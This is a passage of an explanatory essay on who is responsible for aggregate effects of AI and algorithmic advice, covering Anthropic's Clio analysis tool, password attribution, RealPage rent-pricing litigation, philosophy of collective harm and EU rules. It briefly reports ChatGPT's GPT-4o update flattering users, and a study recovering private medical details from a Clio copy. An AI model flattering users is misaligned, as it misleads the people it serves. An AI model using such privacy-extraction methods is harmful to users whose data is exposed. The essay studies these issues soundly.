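The researchers also used Clio to check Anthropic's safety classifiers, programs that flag harmful conversations. The classifiers had wrongly flagged advice on CVs and discussions of monsters in the game Dungeons & Dragons, but had flagged only 31% of the conversations in a group about unrestricted role-play on sensitive themes. These comparisons treat a Claude model's ratings as correct, so they can't reveal mistakes that both the model and the classifiers made.

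Clio can't prove that a pattern is absent and isn't suited to finding rare behaviour. It also can't show what people did after a conversation, so it can count how often the AI recommended taking a train but not how many people took one.

In 2026, Anthropic let three outside groups use the system, now called Anthropic Insights, to study about 250,000 conversations each. Researchers at Stanford found that more than half of the conversations they studied involved consequential tasks, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo. Researchers at Oxford found that users tended to be more positive in conversations where Claude was warm, but this doesn't show whether one caused the other.

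The pilot also showed that the wording of a question can distort the results. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) explains that if researchers ask what went wrong in each conversation and don't allow the answer "nothing", Claude will find a problem in every one. The results will then exaggerate how often things go wrong. Anthropic withheld all the answers to one of Oxford's questions because it suspected that the wording had produced misleading groups. Such errors are hard to catch because the researchers can't read the conversations.

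### The cost to privacy

Clio protects privacy in four main ways. It instructs the models to leave out private information when they describe conversations and again when they summarise groups of them. It discards groups with too few users or conversations, and another model removes any summary that still contains private details. In an analysis of 5,000 conversations, Tamkin and colleagues found no groups with private information in the final output.

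Anthropic drops some of these protections when it uses Clio to investigate misuse. It keeps the small groups, skips the final check, and lets a few authorised staff link the results to individual accounts. It had to identify the keyword accounts before it could remove them.

Unlike differential privacy, these protections have no mathematical guarantee. Readers can also use the totals to work out a number that the system has hidden. If a group contains 100 conversations, and the system reports that 70% showed low frustration and 29% medium, the remaining one must have shown high frustration. Anthropic does not count this as a breach of privacy unless it exposes something about an identifiable person or organisation.

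Anthropic asked privacy specialists at Imperial College London to try to identify users from the 2026 pilot's results, and the specialists could not do so in two weeks. However, in *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) recovered medical details from up to 65% of the artificial conversations they targeted on a local copy of Clio. They do not think the audit rules out such leaks.

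Each study in the pilot used a new random sample of conversations, which made it harder to identify someone by combining results from several studies. But it also meant the outside researchers could not follow the same people for months to see whether their views or habits changed.

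## Who or what is responsible for an outcome nobody asked for?

Once researchers have detected an aggregate effect, people will want to know what caused it and whether anyone is to blame. Something can cause an outcome without being to blame for it, as when a faulty thermometer leads to a wrong diagnosis. A cause is something without which the outcome would have been different. Blame also depends on what a person knew, what else they could have done and what they owed to others.

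### Ninety drivers and one jam

Suppose 100 drivers ask the same app for the best way into town. Two equally long roads lead there, and either one jams if more than 60 cars use it. The app recommends the east road to everyone. Ninety drivers follow the advice, ten take the west road, and the east road jams.

Under the *but-for test*, which courts often use, an act caused an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without it. If 90 cars jam a road and any 89 of them would have been enough to jam it, then by this test no driver caused the jam, although it consisted entirely of their cars.

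In *Responsibility and Blame* (2004), the computer scientists Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed a graded measure of responsibility, which depends on how many other things would have to change before an act became decisive. Suppose 90 drivers cause a jam that takes at least 61 cars. If 29 of the other drivers stayed away, one more absence would prevent the jam, so each driver's degree of responsibility is 1/(29 + 1), or 1/30. This gives every driver some responsibility, but the 90 drivers' degrees add up to 3, so they are not shares of one jam.

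The *Shapley value*, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide the gains from cooperation, does produce shares that add up to one. If the 90 drivers join the road one at a time in random order, the 61st car causes the jam. Each driver is equally likely to be in that car, so each gets a share of 1/90.

We can also count the app as a party. Suppose the drivers would have split evenly between the roads without it, so that the jam requires the app and at least 61 of the 90 drivers. In a random order, the app is decisive if at least 61 drivers come before it. The number of drivers before it is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 90, and 30 of those 91 values are 61 or more. The app's share is therefore 30/91, or 33%, and the drivers divide the other 67%.

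But these shares depend on details that seem to have little to do with responsibility. If it took all 90 cars to jam the road, the app's share would fall to 1/91, the same as each driver's, though its advice would be just as necessary as before. Or suppose one company supplies the app's map, another supplies its route planner, and the jam requires both. Each company's share is then 27%, so dividing the business in two raises its total share from 33% to 55% without changing anything on the road.

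Another approach is to compare policies instead of people. A system's policy is the rule it follows in answering everyone. If nine in ten drivers always do as the app recommends and the rest do the opposite, we get these results:

| Advice | Cars on east road | Cars on west road | Jam |
|---|---|---|---|
| East road for everyone | 90 | 10 | East |
| West road for everyone | 10 | 90 | West |
| East road for half, west road for the other half | 50 | 50 | None |

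The app's policy caused the jam in the sense that advising some drivers to take a different road would have prevented it. This comparison is the most useful one for an operator, who can change the advice but not the drivers. However, the answer depends on the alternative policy chosen for comparison. Compared with sending everyone west, the app's policy only determined which road jammed. The comparison also requires predicting how people would respond to advice they never received.

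This does not clear the drivers either. Their following the advice was also a cause, since the road would not have jammed if only 60 of them had done so. If a road sign would have sent 70 cars east without the app, switching the app off would not have prevented the jam, but dividing the advice between routes still would have. Whether the operator is at fault in that case depends on whether it had a duty to prevent a jam that would have happened without the app, and no causal test can settle that.

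### Tracing a password to the model that wrote it

You can't tell by looking at a car in a traffic jam whether a navigation app sent it there. But some AI outputs carry a trace of their source, and GitGuardian used such traces to work out which models had written passwords that leaked on GitHub.

Its method used *Markov chains*, which record how often each character follows each other character. Suppose a 2 follows half the Ls in one model's passwords, but only one in 70 in random strings. Each "L2" in a leaked password then multiplies by 35 the odds that the password came from that model rather than a random generator. The combined evidence from every pair of neighbouring characters can produce a confident match.

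GitGuardian tested its chains on new passwords from known models. The chains identified the right model 55% of the time and the right provider 65% of the time. With eleven providers, a random guess at the provider would be right about 9% of the time. Some errors arose because models from different companies produce similar patterns. For example, the string `#kL9` appeared in passwords from four providers.

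GitGuardian classified 28,000 leaked passwords as machine-written and attributed 7,951 of them to Anthropic's models, 6,643 to Qwen and 3,184 to Google's models. It left out xAI's models because they often wrote passwords that look human-written, such as "P@ssw0rdS3cur3!2023".

These totals are less certain than the test results. The method picked the 28,000 out of 34 million passwords, so if it wrongly flagged 0.04% of the others, nearly half of the 28,000 would be mistakes. GitGuardian did not publish a false-alarm rate for this step. It found that 41 of the roughly 8,700 code uploads containing a supposed Anthropic password listed Claude as a co-author. That is weak confirmation, though many programmers leave out this optional label.

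Even a match we were certain of would identify only the model. In some cases, a person probably asked a chatbot for a password and pasted it into a settings file. In others, a coding agent on its own put one into the code. Both would leave the same fingerprint, but we might blame a careless user in the first case and the maker of the coding tool in the second.

### How landlords' data became rents

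Rent-setting software has given courts their fullest test so far of who must answer for the combined effect of a shared system. RealPage, a Texas company, is the largest supplier of such software for apartment buildings in the United States. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) describes roughly this process:

1. RealPage collected private data from landlords, including applications, signed leases, renewal offers and expected occupancy. Much of it came directly from the programs that landlords used to run their buildings.
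2. It trained models on such data to predict how likely people were to apply for an apartment or renew a lease.
3. When a landlord ran the software, it combined these predictions with data about the building and its competitors to recommend a rent for each type of apartment.
4. Rules called guardrails adjusted the recommendation. Competitors' rents determined a floor that it could not go below and a ceiling that it could exceed.
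5. The landlord accepted or overrode the recommendation, or let the software accept it automatically.

Suppose competing apartments rent for $1,500 to $2,000. The software could recommend $2,050 but not $1,450. A reviewer who saw the software recommend $2,050 to one landlord for a good apartment would have no reason to object. But limits that block only low recommendations tend to push rents up, and the software can then use each higher rent to make recommendations for the neighbours.

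The Justice Department alleged that RealPage and the landlords knew the software would align rents, and that they spoke of a rising tide lifting all ships. RealPage's lawyer denied any wrongdoing, according to National Mortgage Professional's *RealPage Settles With Justice Department In Software Steering Suit*.

### What the software did to rents

The main defence of pricing software is that it makes landlords more efficient. A landlord who notices falling demand early can cut rents and fill apartments that would otherwise stay empty. In *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, Calder-Wang and Kim (2026) used rents and occupancy in 50 metropolitan areas from 2005 to 2019 to test this defence against the suspicion that landlords were coordinating.

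A recession helps separate the two explanations, because efficient landlords should cut rents faster than others, while coordinating landlords should keep them up. From 2008 to 2010, buildings that used the software charged less than similar buildings without it and had fewer vacancies, so the efficiency defence is at least partly right. During the recovery from 2014 to 2016, the same buildings charged more and had more vacancies, but both explanations predict that.

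Calder-Wang and Kim then compared neighbourhoods and found that where more buildings used the same software, its users charged higher rents and had lower occupancy. If the software only helped landlords respond to demand, rents and occupancy should rise or fall together as more buildings adopt it. Rising costs in those neighbourhoods could have produced the same pattern, so the researchers also modelled how renters in ten cities choose where to live. They used the model to test whether rents better fit each landlord maximising its own profit or all users of the same software maximising their combined profit.

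Before RealPage bought its rival's product in 2017, the data for each of the two main products better fit the assumption that its users maximized their combined profit. The researchers found no significant sign of coordination between users of different products. We would expect this pattern if the common source mattered, but they had no access to the algorithms and could not explain how the coordination arose. They use "coordination" only to describe the level of rents, and draw no conclusion about whether anyone broke the law.

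Estimates of the extra rent vary widely. Calder-Wang and Kim's paper puts it at $25 a month for each of about 4.2 million apartments in 2019. That comes to $1.26 billion a year, although the paper gives a total of about $1.5 billion. Six days after the paper's date, Calder-Wang and Kim presented slides estimating $53 a month.

An earlier White House estimate was higher. The Council of Economic Advisers' *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (2024), which tried to separate the effect of coordination from any gain in efficiency, put the figure at $70 a month, or more than $3.8 billion in 2023, according to the National Low Income Housing Coalition's *White House Council of Economic Advisors Releases Analysis of Costs*.

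The effect may be fairly small if rival buildings are nearly full. In an article published by PYMNTS, Froeb, Tschantz and Sokol explain that landlords gain from coordination because, without it, a tenant might leave an expensive building for a cheaper rival. A nearly full rival can't take many of those tenants anyway, so there is less competition for coordination to remove.

Rents could also rise because pooled data gives every landlord a better picture of demand, even if each still competes. In a preliminary draft, *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination*, Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues (2026) are developing a way to identify rents too high for better information alone to explain. Distinguishing the effects of information from those of coordination matters because banning data sharing would have different effects from banning coordinated pricing.

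### Why courts look for an agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against price-fixing, prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that unreasonably restrain trade, but it does not prohibit high prices. The Justice Department therefore had to allege that landlords had agreed to something. It alleged two agreements, one to share sensitive data through RealPage and one to use its software to align their rents.

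Hotel guests in Las Vegas had a harder case. Over about ten years, several hotels on the Strip had bought the same pricing software, now owned by Cendyn. Cendyn claimed in its marketing that hotels accepted 90% of the software's recommendations. The guests alleged that the hotels had agreed to follow the software, but the trial court found nothing in the complaint to support this, and the guests dropped the claim on appeal. They kept a second claim, that the hotels' separate contracts for the software had raised room prices "in the aggregate".

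In August 2025, the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled against the plaintiffs. The opinion, reproduced in FindLaw's *Gibson v. Cendyn Group*, holds that antitrust law provides "no mechanism" for judging such independent contracts together. Each contract only required a hotel to pay for software and did not restrict how the hotel set its prices, so the contracts together did not restrict pricing either.

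The judges compared Cendyn to a market research firm. Suppose the firm tells several hotels that guests like to sleep late, and they all start charging for a later check-out. The shared information has raised prices, but the hotels still compete for guests. If using the same source were illegal, a business could not hire an adviser its competitors already used. An agreement among the hotels to follow the same recommendations would be different, because each would have less reason to fear that its rivals would undercut it.

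Lawyers picture such a conspiracy as a wheel, with the software company as the hub, its contracts as the spokes, and an agreement among competitors as the rim. Even advice that nobody has to follow can be illegal if the competitors have such an agreement. In a 1960 case, car dealers broke the law by agreeing to use a common price list as a starting point, although each remained free to charge something else.

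The guests did not allege that Cendyn had passed one hotel's confidential data to another or used it in another's recommendations, and the court noted that the result might change if a company shared such data. RealPage was accused of pooling that kind of information. The judges also left open whether a business may hand over its pricing decisions completely.

The guests asked the Supreme Court whether contracts between a pricing company and competing firms are exempt from the usual inquiry into harm to competition, as Bloomberg Law's *High Court Turns Away Price-Fixing Case Against Vegas Hotels* (2026) explains. The court declined to hear the case on 20 April 2026, so the lower court's ruling stands. The case ended before any court measured whether the software had raised room prices.

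Competitors can align their behaviour without an agreement. In an experiment in *Individualized Algorithmic Advice as a Strategic Signal on Competitive Markets* (2025), people running competing firms received biased advice from an algorithm and kept close to it, although they could not communicate. The game had a fixed end and only a few competitors, so real markets may differ. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) finds that prices can rise above the competitive level simply because sellers rely on flawed models of demand. A law that applies only to agreements may miss both effects, although customers would pay more either way.

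### What RealPage may still do

RealPage and the Justice Department announced a settlement in November 2025. It includes no damages and no admission of wrongdoing, as Rico (2025) reported for the Associated Press. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) sets out these main terms:

| Feature | Under the settlement |
|---|---|
| Competitors' private data in recommendations | Banned, with narrow exceptions |
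| Competitors' private data in training | Allowed if at least 12 months old and not from active leases |
| Price floor and ceiling | Landlords must be able to let rents go as far below the floor as above the ceiling |
| Automatic acceptance | Each landlord must choose its own limits |
| Rewards for accepting recommendations | Banned |

In the earlier example, if the software can recommend 5% above the ceiling, or $2,100, a landlord must also be able to let it recommend 5% below the floor, or $1,425. One exception lets a building with less than two years of records use data from a building in another metropolitan area. The terms last seven years, but the government can end them after four. A monitor will check compliance for three years, and the government can inspect the software's code. Having one product to inspect helps because, as Hedden and Raghavan point out, outcomes are easier to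 check when they depend on a single algorithm.

The settlement still lets competing landlords use the same software, with models trained on one another's older data. It should help a good deal if rents rose because RealPage used current private data in its recommendations, but it may help less if they rose because many landlords relied on the same model.

A federal judge in North Carolina approved the Justice Department's settlement with RealPage in May 2026 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). But North Carolina told WSOC-TV that its own case was continuing, and a group of states has argued that the federal deal does not affect their claims (Law360, *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*). LivCor, a landlord, also settled with nine states for $7 million (MLex, 2026, *LivCor deal with states approved by US judge in RealPage litigation*).

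Renters sued separately. Their settlements created a fund of $359,925,000 for people who rented in buildings licensed to use the software between October 2018 and November 2025 (Angeion Group, *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*). The settling defendants deny wrongdoing. The court has since approved the settlements (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). The fund equals about three months of the extra rent in Calder-Wang and Kim's paper. Renters do not have to show that the software raised their own rent, so the fund also avoids a problem of attribution.

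### Two states change the rule

California still requires an agreement but has made it easier to bring a case. Its law, AB 325, took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers "common" pricing algorithms, which have at least two users and rely on competitors' data, as Cleary Gottlieb's *California’s Antitrust Law Amendments Kick In, Targeting Algorithmic Pricing* explains. It is illegal to use or distribute one as part of a contract or conspiracy that restrains trade. The law firm Pillsbury notes that a separate provision bans coercing another business into adopting a recommended price.

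Under the new law, a complaint needs to show only that an agreement is plausible. According to the California Legislature's analysis, the complaint no longer has to include facts that tend to rule out independent action. A case like the one against Cendyn might therefore get further in a California court, but the guests would eventually have to prove an agreement or coercion.

New York went further, though only for housing. Its law took effect in December 2025 and was the first statewide ban on using pricing algorithms to set residential rents, according to Multifamily Dive. Newsday says it covers software that recommends rents, renewal terms or ideal occupancy levels. The law therefore targets the advice itself, which removes the difficulty of finding an agreement but creates a different difficulty.

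RealPage sued to block New York's algorithmic pricing law. It argues that recommendations are speech and that the state is violating the First Amendment by restricting lawful advice (Foley & Lardner, *How Companies Can Roll With NY's New Algorithmic Pricing Rules*, 2025). New York asked the court to dismiss the suit in January 2026, and RealPage opposed the motion in February (Law360, *RealPage, Inc. v. James*). If RealPage's argument succeeds, other states may find it harder to regulate a system for the combined effect of individually lawful advice.

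### Harms too small to notice

Philosophers disagree in a similar way about people who each do almost no harm. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagined a thousand torturers and a thousand victims. Each torturer presses a button that increases every victim's pain by an amount too small to notice, but together they cause agony. Parfit concluded that each torturer still acts wrongly, because an act that harms nobody can be wrong if it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm.

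Shelly Kagan replied in *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011) that we do not need this principle, because some of the acts must make a difference. Suppose a shop orders 25 more chickens each time it has sold 25. Most purchases have no effect on how many chickens farmers raise, but one in 25 triggers an order for 25 more. A customer who does not know which purchase will trigger the order should expect each purchase to add one chicken on average. If raising chickens is cruel, that expected effect is a good enough reason not to buy one.

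Kagan thought the torturers' case must work similarly. If we ask a victim after each press whether it hurts more than at the start, the victim will answer "no" after the first press and "yes" after the last. The answer must change at some point, and the press just before the change made a difference.

Julia Nefsky objected in *Consequentialism and the Problem of Collective Harm* (2011) that this does not follow. "Hurts more" may be a vague description, like "heap". Removing grains from a heap of sand one at a time will eventually leave no heap, but there may be no single grain whose removal destroyed it. Similarly, a victim's answer could change at some point even though no single press made the pain worse.

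The drivers' case has no such vagueness, because the 61st car jams the road. Kagan's reasoning therefore seems to apply to it, but shared advice can undermine that reasoning. Suppose a jam delays everyone on the road by 20 minutes, and one driver thinks that any number of the other 99 drivers, from 0 to 99, is equally likely to be there. There is a 1% chance that exactly 60 are, and joining them would then delay them by a total of 1,200 minutes. The expected delay to others is 12 minutes, which is a reason to take the other road.

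Suppose the driver knows that each of the others follows the app with a probability of 90%. The chance that exactly 60 of them follow it is about one in 100 trillion, so the expected harm from the driver's own choice is practically zero. As people follow the same advice more reliably, the jam becomes more certain, but each driver has less reason to avoid contributing to it.

Parfit's principle would still apply to these drivers, though it seems harsh on people who didn't know what the others were doing. Nefsky suggested instead, in *How You Can Help, Without Making a Difference* (2017), that an act can help bring about a result without being decisive, as long as the result might otherwise fail to occur for lack of such acts. On this view, a driver who ignores the app could help prevent the jam, but only while there is a real possibility that enough others will do the same.

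Calling each answer harmless is a much better defence for a user than for the company that supplies all the answers. Each of Parfit's torturers controls one small step, but the company sets the policy for everyone, and changing it would make a large and obvious difference.

### Many hands in one company

Blaming the company does not show which of its employees is at fault. Dennis Thompson called this *the problem of many hands* in a 1980 article about public officials. Because so many people contribute to a government's decisions, it can be hard, even in principle, to say who is morally responsible for the result. AI companies have the same problem. The GPT-4o update that led ChatGPT to flatter its users combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own.

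Thompson rejected automatically blaming the person at the top, because this can punish someone who could not have known about a decision. Thompson also rejected blaming only the organisation as a whole, because this lets everyone who made the decision escape blame. Thompson proposed judging individuals by what they contributed and whether they had an excuse, such as compulsion or ignorance, though ignorance is a poor excuse for people who should have known.

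In later work, Thompson put more emphasis on preventing the next failure, including by assigning particular people to watch for faults in how an organisation works. For aggregate effects, that means making somebody responsible for checking the combined effect of the answers as well as the individual answers.

### An answer as a policy

Anthropic has asked its model, Claude, to take on part of this task. In January 2026 the company published a constitution describing how it wants Claude to think and behave. It suggests that Claude imagine everyone who might plausibly send a particular message and consider which way of responding would be best for that whole group. Some requests are so dangerous that Claude should refuse even if only one sender in a million would misuse the answer. Others are fine even if most senders mean harm, because the answer could do little damage or has large benefits.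 The constitution also notes that copies of a model make highly correlated choices, so consistent mistakes compound.

This is a better standard than judging each reply as if it were the only one, but it does not solve every case. If 100 drivers ask which road to take, no single reply is best, because giving everyone the same reply jams the recommended road. Claude would have to recommend each road about half the time, and models are bad at making such random choices unless they use a random-number program. Having each copy reason about what the others will recommend can also fail, as it did with the AI commuters who nearly all avoided the quieter road.

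The exercise also covers one message at a time. Each of the two questions that together revealed a colleague's salary would pass, because nearly everyone who asks for a team's average pay has an innocent reason. A written aim does not guarantee the behaviour either, since Claude Opus 4.6, the model that favoured one password, came out after Anthropic had published the constitution.

### Duties that do not depend on fault

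The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms and search engines to look for collective harm before anyone proves that they caused it. They must assess their *systemic risks* at least once a year, and again before introducing features likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The assessment covers harm from both the design of their algorithms and the way people use the service. Where they find a risk, they must take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures to reduce it.

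The risks named in the Act include those to fundamental rights, elections, public debate, public health and children. They can arise without any agreement among users or any illegal answer, so a chatbot's slight political lean could be a systemic risk even if every reply were acceptable. The duties begin four months after the Commission notifies a company that its service is on the list. ChatGPT joined the list in August 2026, so OpenAI's first assessment should be due in December.

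The companies assess themselves, however, and the list of risks is incomplete. Google Maps has been subject to the Act since 2023, but the Act does not mention traffic congestion. A town that wanted Google to deal with crowded side streets would have to argue that the crowding threatened something on the list, such as public health.

The EU's AI Act sets separate duties for general-purpose models, which can perform many tasks. It presumes that a model could pose systemic risks if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The provider must then test the model, assess and reduce EU-level systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The definition of systemic risk includes foreseeable harm to "society as a whole" that can spread at scale, which is broad enough to cover harm from many correlated answers.

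The code of practice that helps providers comply requires them to address four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over AI; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Manipulation here means strategically distorting people's beliefs or behaviour. An accidental bias across millions of ordinary answers does not clearly qualify, so a provider would have to identify it as a further risk. Rent-setting software is not a general-purpose model, so these duties would not apply to it however many landlords used it.
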